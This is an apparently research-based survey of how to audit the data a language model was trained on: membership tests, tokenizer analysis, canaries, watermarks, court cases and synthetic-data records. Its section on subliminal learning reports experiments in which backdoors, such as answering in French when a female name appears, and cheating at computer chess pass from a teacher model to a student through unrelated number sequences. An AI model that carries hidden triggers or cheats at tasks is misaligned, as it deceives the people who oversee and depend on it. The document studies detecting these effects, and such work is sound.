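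A membership test can be unfair even when the training and held-out texts come from the same collection. On the Pile's mathematics problems, perplexity separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.67 for both a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model. If memorization explained this result, the AUC should have been much higher for the larger model, so the training and held-out problems probably differ in some other way.

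Researchers have since built benchmarks that control for such differences. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. If the order of the data is random, text used for training shortly before a copy was saved is of the same kind as text used afterwards. The benchmark therefore uses the earlier text as members for that copy and the later text as non-members.

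*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the open data of OLMo 2 to match members with non-members at several training stages. The best of the 18 methods tested reached an AUC of 0.68. Results improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. Text from mid-training was the easiest to detect, though Shi and colleagues attribute this to the curated mathematics in it and not to the stage itself. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by up to 0.42 and affected all 15 methods that work without labelled examples.

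A fair test is harder to build for a closed model because nobody outside the company knows which texts were in the training data. Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, keeping only pairs of similar length. This removes differences in subject, but a new version may still mention recent events. They also proposed a method that doesn't need the model's probabilities. It gives the model the start of a text, collects many continuations and measures how many runs of words they share with the real ending. On the original WikiMIA, this method reached an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, but that figure may also reflect the difference in date between members and non-members.

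A simple safeguard is to check whether a "blind" test that ignores the model does as well as the membership test. *Leak It* (2026) began as a proposal for a new membership score, but the score failed this comparison, and the project switched to extracting text word for word.

### Pooling evidence from many documents

A score that is nearly useless for one document can be informative about thousands. Suppose training makes a publisher's articles look more suspicious by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. If the publisher compares the average score of n suspect articles with that of n articles known to be unused, the difference has a standard error of

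√(2/n)

standard deviations. With 100 articles in each group, the standard error is 0.14, larger than the effect itself. With 5,000 in each group it is 0.02, and the effect is five standard errors from zero.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, builds on this idea. As Wu and Cao describe it, the tester needs a suspect collection and a comparison collection that the developer certainly did not use. The tester splits each collection in two and computes many membership scores for every document. The tester then uses the first halves to train a small model that combines the scores to best separate the two collections, and checks whether the combined score also separates the second halves. If it does, the suspect collection was probably in the training data, although the result does not show which of its documents were included.

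This conclusion depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the model would give similar results on both collections if it had trained on neither. Pooling magnifies every difference between the collections, including those unrelated to training. If the comparison articles are a year newer and therefore slightly harder to predict, 5,000 of them will give an equally impressive result against a developer who used none of the publisher's work. Wu and Cao warn of a high false-positive rate for this reason. The novelist could use unpublished chapters for comparison, but she may have left them out of the book because they were different.

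### What a tokenizer shows about the mix

An outsider may care more about how much of the corpus is Japanese or computer code than about particular documents. The tokenizer provides some evidence of these proportions, and many developers publish theirs because they charge customers by the token.

Most large models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters and finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, such as "t" and "h". It joins them into a new token, "th", and repeats the process on the updated text, perhaps joining "th" and "e" next. Each new token gets the next number, so the numbering preserves the order of the merges, which depends on how common each pair was.

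Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that this order can reveal the mix of languages or sources. Suppose the sample contains only English and French, with English making up a share a. In every 1,000 pairs of letters, "th" occurs 30 times in English and twice in French, while "es" occurs 12 times in English and 28 times in French (these figures are invented). If the tokenizer merged "th" before "es", then

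30a + 2(1 − a) > 12a + 28(1 − a)

so English makes up more than 59% of the sample. Suppose it also merged "qu", with one occurrence in English and ten in French, before "wh", with six and none. English must then make up less than 67%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and together they can narrow the range much further. The answer is only as good as the analyst's own samples of English and French, which supply the frequencies.

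In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common each individual token was in a hidden corpus. They built tokenizers from known text and plotted each token's number in the vocabulary against its share of the text, on logarithmic scales. The points formed a similar downward-sloping band for different languages and for web pages, encyclopedia articles, code and mathematics. They fitted several lines through this band and used them to estimate any token's share of an unknown sample from its number alone.

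The method's average error was about 5.7% for SmolLM and 4.9% for Pythia, two published tokenizers whose training text is available for checking. The Pythia figure, and probably the others for individual tokens, measures the error in the logarithm of the token's share. For a token that makes up one in 100,000, a 5% error in the logarithm means that the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. Two tokens with neighbouring numbers also get almost the same estimate, however different their true shares are.

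The estimates are more useful when added up to give the share of each type of text. For SmolLM, whose text was 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic text and 1.6% Python code, the reported average error was about 6%, compared with 9.1% for Hayase and colleagues' method. The known text used for calibration has to be varied, since calibrating on code alone roughly doubled the token-level error in another test. The method also works less well for tokenizers built in other ways. Nobody outside the companies can check its estimates for GPT, Qwen or DeepSeek, because the training text for those models is not public.

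A tokenizer can also provide evidence that a particular collection was in its training data. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, note that OpenAI's tokenizers include the token "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name. A string so rare elsewhere is unlikely to have become a token unless the training sample contained a lot of text with that name in it. Training a tokenizer takes little compute, so Tong and colleagues could use a method close to LiRA, building many tokenizers with and without a collection and comparing their unusual tokens with those of the target. This gave an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and larger collections were easier to detect. Developers can weaken the test by removing rare tokens, but the tokenizer then compresses text less well.

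All of these methods describe the text the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text it used to train the model. Developers usually fix the tokenizer before training begins, so it cannot reflect a later decision to repeat the code or add synthetic text. Some developers also reuse an old tokenizer. GPT-3 had the same tokenizer as GPT-2, so the merge order contains no information about the data OpenAI added for GPT-3.

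## What would prove that a model was trained on a particular text?

A high membership score may convince a novelist that a developer used her book, but a judge will ask how often the test gives a high score when the developer did not use the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can determine this rate for a large commercial model.

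### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues treat the accusation that a model was trained on a particular book as a statistical test. The accuser has to show that her evidence would be very unlikely if the model had not trained on the book, so she needs to know the test's false-positive rate. They define that rate by imagining a developer who collects the book with the rest of the training data, then flips a coin just before training to decide whether to keep it. The false-positive rate is the share of possible models trained on the same data without the book that would give it a score at least as suspicious as the one she observed.

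The novelist has only one model and does not know whether it was trained on her book. To compare it with models trained without her book, she would have to train many such copies herself. She has neither the rest of the data nor the training code, and even the developer could hardly afford to train that many. LiRA makes this comparison, but only for models small enough to train hundreds of copies.

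The usual substitute is to score other texts that the model certainly did not train on and count how many look suspicious. This gives a false-positive rate across many texts for one model, but proving that a model trained on a particular text requires the rate for that text across many models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of all models trained without a certain text predict it very well, and no model predicts any other unused text well. The true false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but a check on other unused texts would put it at zero.

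The comparison texts must also resemble the suspect text. Texts from after the model's training cutoff often don't, as the previous section explained. An accuser can reduce the difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff, but then she learns nothing about older works. Also, if the developer copied her website a year before the cutoff, the model trained on her older texts but on none of the ones she is testing.

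Unpublished drafts have a different problem, even if they are as good as the final version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan sites. The model will still predict the books better with the name "Harry Potter" in them, because publishing the books spread that name to other pages. Someone who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

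A text can also look suspicious because the model trained on something similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks with a low false-positive rate overall often flagged unused items that resembled training items. Among these near neighbours, the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times higher. They describe a hypothetical court case in which the accuser presents a list of flagged items and the defendant shows that the test also flags similar items that everyone agrees are new. They conclude that the attacks can identify the kind of data a model memorised, but not which item it trained on. Their examples are images, so the figures may not apply to language models, but near neighbours are common in web text. A developer could also try to refute an accusation by presenting a training history without the disputed text,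 which a later section covers.

### Limiting the share of false accusations

As the previous section showed, most of a test's flags can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is known and low. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. If the test flags 5% of the used documents and 1% of the unused ones, it produces 5 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

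Two statistical frameworks limit this share directly. One is from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, and the other is *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*. Both start with n comparison documents that the developer certainly did not use, and give each candidate document a p-value:

p = (1 + number of comparison documents at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

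They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995. It sorts the m candidates by p-value and finds the largest r for which the r-th lowest p-value is at most r × q / m, where q is the share of accusations the publisher will allow to be wrong. They accuse only the r documents with the lowest p-values.

In the example, a cutoff of p = 0.01 would flag up to 10 of the 1,000 documents by chance. With q at 10%, the procedure therefore requires at least 100 documents below that cutoff. The publisher has about 14, so it can't accuse anyone unless some of them have much lower p-values.

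Liu and colleagues relax this requirement by estimating how many of the candidate documents the developer used. Unused documents have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used ones rarely have values near 1, so counting the values near 1 gives an estimate of the share of unused documents. Multiplying every p-value by that share lowers it, so more documents can be flagged as used.

On WikiMIA, the benchmark of older and newer Wikipedia pages, 4.94% of the method's identifications were wrong when the limit on wrong identifications was 5%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But it found few of the documents used in training when the limit was strict. At a limit of 10%, it found between 0.5% and 5.9% of them, depending on the model and the score. It found 86% in one case, but with a limit of 50%, which allows half of the identifications to be wrong.

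The other framework is designed for long documents, in which only a few passages may contain evidence. It gives each passage its own p-value and averages cot(πp) over the document. This value is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and about 318 for a p-value of 0.001, so a few passages with strong evidence can outweigh many uninformative ones. A separate test compares the scores of a whole collection with those of the unused documents. The table shows results for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which the model had trained on.

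| Documents | Stage of training | Used documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections flagged | Used documents identified at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | About 75% (30 papers) to 100% (100 papers) | Under 10% |
| Synthetic text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 97–100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

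With 100 papers, the test flagged every collection, but the procedure could identify fewer than one in ten of the papers that the model had trained on. Learning how to combine the framework's scores also requires some documents whose membership in the training data is already known, and an outsider may not have these.

Another experiment, on books, has the same weakness as WikiMIA because it treated 105 books published by 2021 as used in training and 60 books from 2023 as unused.

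### When the comparison is unfair

Like dataset inference, both frameworks depend on exchangeability, which here means that a candidate not used in training must be equally likely to have any rank among the comparison documents.

*A Statistical Framework* also calculates the effect of violating this assumption. If the joint distribution of all the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ, the limit on wrong accusations rises from q to q + δ. With a limit of 10% and a δ of 0.3, up to 40% of accusations could be wrong. An outsider cannot measure δ for a closed model, and small differences between individual documents can add up to a large δ over a whole collection. The assumption failed in one version of the medical experiment, in which the comparison set contained too many long answers. In that version, the share of wrong identifications exceeded the 10% limit when the model had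 trained on only 10% of the candidates.

Liu and colleagues suggest using texts from after the training cutoff for comparison, a practice that Zhang and colleagues reject. The risk in a real case is that an old page the developer left out will look like training data when compared with new pages. The WikiMIA results do not settle the disagreement, because all the pages in that benchmark that were left out are newer than the ones used in training.

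The mathematics of these frameworks is sound, but the accuser still has to persuade a judge that the comparison documents are fair. A data owner could strengthen its case by planning ahead, for example by withholding a random tenth of its records from release to use for comparison later. This would work better for dull records than for a famous novel, since few people will write about the records after their release.

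### Canaries

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: canaries, watermarks and extraction of the text itself. A canary is a random string that the owner plants in a text before publishing it.

The novelist could write down 1,000 random strings, draw one and hide it in her web page. When a new model appears, she measures how well it predicts each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model did not train on her page, its ranking has nothing to do with her draw. At most k strings can be in the top k places, and hers is equally likely to be any of the N strings on her list, so

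P(planted string ranks in the top k) ≤ k / N

The p-value is 1/1,000 if her string comes first and 0.02 if it comes twentieth. She does not need to retrain the model, because the probability comes from her own random draw. But she must prove that she made the draw beforehand, for example by publishing a hash of the list and the chosen string. The string should also be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. If another site copies her whole page, including the string, a positive result may only mean that the model trained on the copy.

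A string hidden in a page's code may never reach the model, because the extraction program can drop it. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) instead placed their canaries between the visible words, using 121 Unicode characters that readers cannot see. Each canary consists of a cue and a reply. An auditor gives the model text containing the cue and checks whether the reply appears in the output, which does not require the model's probabilities.

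The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, 40 or 60 of which carried a canary. It tested 30 combinations of model, dataset and canary, and detected the canary in 29. In more than 100,000 prompts, the models never produced the reply from a canary that was not in their training data. An owner could still use such a test to prove a false-positive rate no lower than 1 in 100, because each planted canary was compared with only 99 others.

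These canaries survived six standard cleaning pipelines, but a developer who knows about them can easily strip out the characters. The test would then miss a real use, though it would not produce a false accusation. Someone could cause one by copying a known canary into unrelated text. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and do not claim that the method works for pretraining, where the marked documents would be a far smaller share of the data. Canaries also cannot help an author whose book is already in circulation.

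### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random signal through the wording of the text. A language model writes or rewrites the text using a secret random key, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model slightly favours green tokens, and anyone with the key can count them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens, when chance would produce about 9. The probability of getting that many by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

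Such a count shows only that the passage carries the watermark. But models that train on watermarked text pick up a trace of it, as Sander and colleagues showed in 2024, and go on to favour the same green tokens in their own output. To test a suspect model, the owner collects T tokens of its output, counts the green ones, g, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green and 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 4. If the tokens were independent, this would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. The key is random, so a model that never saw the watermarked text has no reason to favour its green list.

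Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect the trace with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is 500 documents in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but 500 billion tokens in the running corpus, far more than any novelist or newspaper could supply.

The novelist would also have to let a model choose some of her words. The method is better suited to a developer who suspects that a competitor trained on its chatbot's output, because the developer can watermark everything the chatbot writes. Even then, the competitor may have collected the output from web pages where users had posted it.

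### Extracting the text

If a model reproduces a long passage from the novelist's book, she does not need a subtle statistical test. She only has to rule out that the model produced the passage by chance or copied it from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose an approximate bound:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

This assumes that a model that had never seen the passage would assign about the same probability to every plausible output. Nobody can count plausible outputs exactly, so researchers rely on rules of thumb. The passage should be around 50 tokens (two or three sentences) or longer, and the prompt should be short or look random. The passage should also be hard to guess, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" without having been trained on that text.

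The predictability of a passage's wording matters as much as its length. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage could guess each next token correctly with a 50% probability, a high estimate for fiction. It would produce 50 tokens in a row with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Even after a million prompts, the chance of a false positive would be about one in a billion. For a standard legal notice, the probability might be 95% per token, and the model would produce all 50 tokens on about 8% of attempts.

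Li and colleagues object that extraction gives no controlled error rate. The number of plausible outputs is indeed a guess, but for a long passage of original prose it could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the conclusion. The bigger drawback is that extraction often fails even when the model trained on the text, as Hayes and colleagues showed in their 2025 experiments.

A summary is much weaker evidence than a reproduced passage. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

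### What courts have accepted

In November 2025, the Munich regional court relied on reproduced text when it ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Very simple prompts had made ChatGPT output the complete lyrics of well-known songs, such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" (SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025)). According to the first headnote of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. DW (2025) reported that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Zhang and colleagues reason similarly, looking for a long, hard-to-guess output from a short prompt.

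However, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, because nobody disputed it (Klos, 2025). The parties disagreed about whether the models had memorised the lyrics, and the court treated memorisation as a form of copying. The ruling is therefore a precedent for proving memorisation, and only indirectly for proving that a text was used in training. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the higher regional court, so the ruling is not final.

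The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again found memorisation because people could get the original songs out of the model. But in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, a British court had taken the view that a model does not contain copies.

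In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American class action by authors, the evidence came from the company's own records, which Anthropic had to hand over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side discloses relevant documents. Such records can identify a book by its file even if the model cannot reproduce any of its sentences, and using them does not require estimating a false-positive rate. But a download record shows only that the company had a copy, so the authors would need further records to show that the copy was used in training.

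In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but he did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept in its library. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion over some 500,000 books, as Li and colleagues note, so no trial established which of those books each model had trained on.

Discovery helps only an owner whose lawsuit gets that far. Rezaei and Liu suggest that membership inference could help earlier by guiding an investigation towards better evidence. If the novelist's publisher found that a model predicted its catalogue suspiciously well, it could ask for the download logs and training manifests that cover those books.

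## What can be shown about data written by models?

When a developer has a model write training text, the developer can keep a complete record of the text's origin. When model-written text comes from a web crawl instead, nothing in the crawl shows which model wrote it, what the prompt was, or how much someone edited the result. A detector can estimate whether a model was involved, and a watermark can identify the model if its owner added one, but neither recovers the prompt.

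### What a full generation record holds

Suppose the developer of the example corpus gives a model the rye bread recipe and asks it to write a chemistry lesson about fermentation. A full record of the lesson has seven parts.

| Part | What the developer stores | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The model's name, version and a hash of its weights | Which model wrote the lesson |
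| Prompt | All instructions, including any the model received before the request | What the developer asked for |
| Source passage | The recipe and its place in the manifest | Where the lesson's facts should come from |
| Sampling settings | The random seed, and how freely the model could pick less likely words | Whether a rerun should give the same text |
| Filters | The programs that checked the output, with their thresholds | What the developer selected for |
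| Rejections | How many outputs the filters removed, and why | How typical the lesson is of the generator |
| Training target | Whether the new model learns from the text alone or also from the generator's probabilities | What information reaches the new model |

These records let the developer make claims that nobody could make about web pages, such as "this model wrote every document in the collection, each from a passage on this list". An auditor can test the claim by rerunning some of the prompts and comparing hashes, although hardware differences will make some accurate records fail. The auditor can then compute the probability of the stored text under the recorded model and prompt, and compare it with the probability of text the model generates during the audit.

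The developer also doesn't need a classifier to know which subjects and intended readers it asked for. It still has to read a sample to check whether the text matches the request.

Text that passes a filter may not be typical of the model that generated it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) needed documents with no trace of animals and kept only about 8,000 of 60,000. In one experiment, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) kept the half of the outputs most characteristic of the generating model. A reader could not tell that half from a random half without a record of the filter.

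### Cosmopedia

Cosmopedia, which Hugging Face published in 2024, comes close to this standard. It contains 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts, stories and articles written by the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. One part has 10,345,867 records based on extracts from web pages. According to *A Statistical Framework*, each record includes the generated text, the prompt, and labels for the source, format, intended audience and length.

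In one record on Hugging Face, the prompt quotes an extract from a web page about a discount rate calculator. Mixtral responded with a 614-token explanation that starts with "Hello there!" and mentions a piggy bank early on. Because the prompt includes the extract, a reader can check whether the explanation is faithful to it.

The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, also points to code for building the prompts, generating the text, removing near-copies and checking for overlap with benchmarks. Generating the whole collection took more than 10,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. At that rate, an auditor with one chip could regenerate 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each in about half an hour.

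The individual records have no field for the address of the web page, the sampling settings or the outputs that the team discarded. A larger gap is that Mistral released the weights of its Mixtral model but not the training data, so readers can tell from the record which model wrote the explanation of discount rates but can't trace what the model learned about them to a source.

This matters less when a model only rewrites a source. DatologyAI distinguishes such rephrasing from text that a model generates largely from what it learned in training. In a rephrased recipe, most of the facts should come from the source page, and the auditor can check them against it. In a lesson with no source, the facts come from the generator's training corpus, which the auditor may never see. That corpus may also contain synthetic text, so the auditor may have to trace a fact back through several models. A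 generator can also reproduce a passage it memorised, so the novelist's sentences could appear in a synthetic story even if no prompt mentions her.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a generator's traits from text unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers without telling it about the animal, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

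Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in up to 50.4% afterward.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills and more complicated behaviour can also pass through unrelated data:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
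| To count letters in a text | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% correct | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% in French | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with male names or no name |
| To cheat in a computer chess game | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly all games | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

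The letter-counting student learned from the teacher's text alone. In the other two experiments, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens, which an auditor who reads only the text would not see. With text alone, transferring the French backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many as with the probabilities, and the backdoor appeared in at most 17.0% of answers.

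### Why reading the data misses the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They measured how an instruction to love cats changes these numbers on average:

teacher's shift = average activations with the cat instruction − average activations with a neutral one

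The shift makes the teacher model talk about cats when somebody asks about animals, but it also slightly changes which digits the model tends to write, though the digits mean nothing to a reader. A student model with the same internal structure can learn to predict those digits by acquiring the same shift, and with it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

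A single shift probably does not explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a shift directly for counting letters, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. The highest count in the shift's training data was ten. It got no answers right above that, while the student got 11.1% right.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began a sequence with each number, then replaced every number in ordinary sequences with a random draw at those frequencies. This random data passed on 40 to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor could notice unusual frequencies by comparing the data with output from an unbiased copy of the generator, but the frequencies alone would not show that the trait was a love of elephants.

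Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether a language model could work out the trait from the data. They showed GPT-5.4-mini examples of the numbers and asked it to propose the instruction the teacher had received. The model made proposals over many rounds and was shown a score for each earlier one. It never named the animal in 20 runs.

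Their own method named it in 18 of 20. It searches for the instruction under which the original model would best predict the data. In theory, the average loss for a candidate instruction s is

loss(s) = randomness of the teacher's answers + difference between the teacher's probabilities and those under s

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero when s is the teacher's real instruction. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the method first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the instruction's place in the model. It then prompts the model to put that block into words, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. On one set of cat data, the method recovered an instruction to be an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

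The method even recovered traits from data that hardly changed the student. It was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues biased the teacher by shifting its activations instead of instructing it. It also needs access to a suitable model's weights, so a developer who knows the generator has a better chance of finding a trait than someone with only the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that another test could use the changes a dataset would make to a model's weights.

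Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that generated data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer could also train one student model on the data and another on output from a neutral generator, then compare their behaviour. This test covers only traits that somebody thought to look for. For example, a comparison of favourite animals would miss the French backdoor.

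### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains far fewer values than full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million values, while LoRA of rank 8 trains only 64,000.

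In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32. It almost disappeared at rank 512, where the student mentioned wolves in 10.3% of answers, and the animal preferences did not transfer at all with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. A student trained with Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers when they removed those instructions for the test. With instructions naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

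Tang and colleagues have since passed on a preference using full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, although one small model does not show how common the effect is without LoRA. The learning rate may explain part of the pattern that Nief and colleagues found, because the best rate can differ between LoRA ranks.

Their evidence that the effect is fragile holds up better. Two Llama models picked up almost nothing in Hu and colleagues' standard setup, but acquired the preferences after the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's instructions. So a failed transfer is weak evidence that the data is harmless.

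### Does the student have to be the same model?

Early experiments suggested that teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning the same pretrained weights. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on text from their Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a student trained on text from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Blank and colleagues' explanation would predict this failure, because two models can represent the same idea with different activations.

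Tang and colleagues tested this more widely by varying the starting weights, training data and model design. They trained many students on number sequences and counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every student trained on neutral numbers did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
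| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows far more successes than expected by chance, so the effect does not strictly require a shared base model, although sharing one makes it much stronger for number sequences. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

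In another method, the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. This method passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the researchers had filtered all mentions of bears out of the text. The student may have learned partly from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, since removing those names from the calculation greatly weakened the effect in a related test.

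Most of these experiments used small models, narrow data and deliberately biased teachers, so they do not show how often traits spread in ordinary training. They do give developers a reason to be most careful with output from a model that shares the student's base model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the generator and the prompt affected the traits a student acquired from synthetic examples. A developer that records both can at least find the affected documents if someone later discovers a problem with the generator.

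### Loss of diversity

Synthetic text can also do harm by being too uniform. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models wrote increasingly repetitive text.

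Chance alone can cause this. Suppose that one document in a corpus of a million describes a rare bread, and that every model reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly. If the model writes a new corpus of a million documents, the probability that none of them describes the bread is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

Once the bread is missing, no later model in the chain can learn about it. The probability that it is missing by the tenth generation is 84%. Real models may lose it sooner, because developers often make them favour their most likely words.

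If the developer keeps the original documents in every generation, their content cannot disappear from the training data. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round of synthetic data to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In the simple statistical model they analysed, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when data was replaced, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its initial value when data accumulated.

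Developers now usually combine synthetic and human text, or have the generator rewrite human sources. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text showed no sign of collapse at the sizes tested, but textbook-style text produced some of the degradation that the theory of model collapse predicts. The experiments are good evidence that synthetic text need not damage the next model, but they cover only one round of generation, so they are weak evidence about what happens after many.

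The AI text in web crawls is harder to manage because nobody recorded which pages were written by humans. Developers can keep older crawls, but those contain nothing about recent events.

### Measuring diversity

Cosmopedia's creators tried to get variety by combining different source texts, formats and audiences, as Hugging Face explains. Whether such a plan worked is a question about the output. One measure is entropy, which can be applied to topics, opening words or anything else a program can count:

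H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of documents in category i, and 2^H is the number of equally common categories that would give the same H. In the earlier sample of 10,000 mathematics problems by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word, so H for opening words is at most 3.46, equivalent to 11 equally common words. The generation record may help explain such a result, for example by showing that an engineer used the same random seed for every request.

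Developers can also measure the share of five-word sequences that are distinct, the share of near-copies, and the distances between the documents' embedding vectors. They need to compare each figure with the same measurement for human text of the same kind and quantity, because the share of distinct sequences normally falls as a collection grows.

These measures can miss the earliest stage of collapse, since losing thousands of rare subjects barely changes an average. A more direct test is to list names or facts that each appear about once per million documents in human text, then count how many appear in a million synthetic documents. If the generator preserved those proportions and wrote its documents independently, about 63% would appear at least once. A much lower figure would suggest that rare content is disappearing. The developer should also check that the text is accurate, because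 random gibberish scores well on several measures of diversity.

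## Can it be proved that a given dataset produced a given model?

Manifests, samples and searches describe files, so they cannot rule out that the developer also trained on an unrecorded collection of pirated novels. Ruling that out requires linking the files to the finished model.

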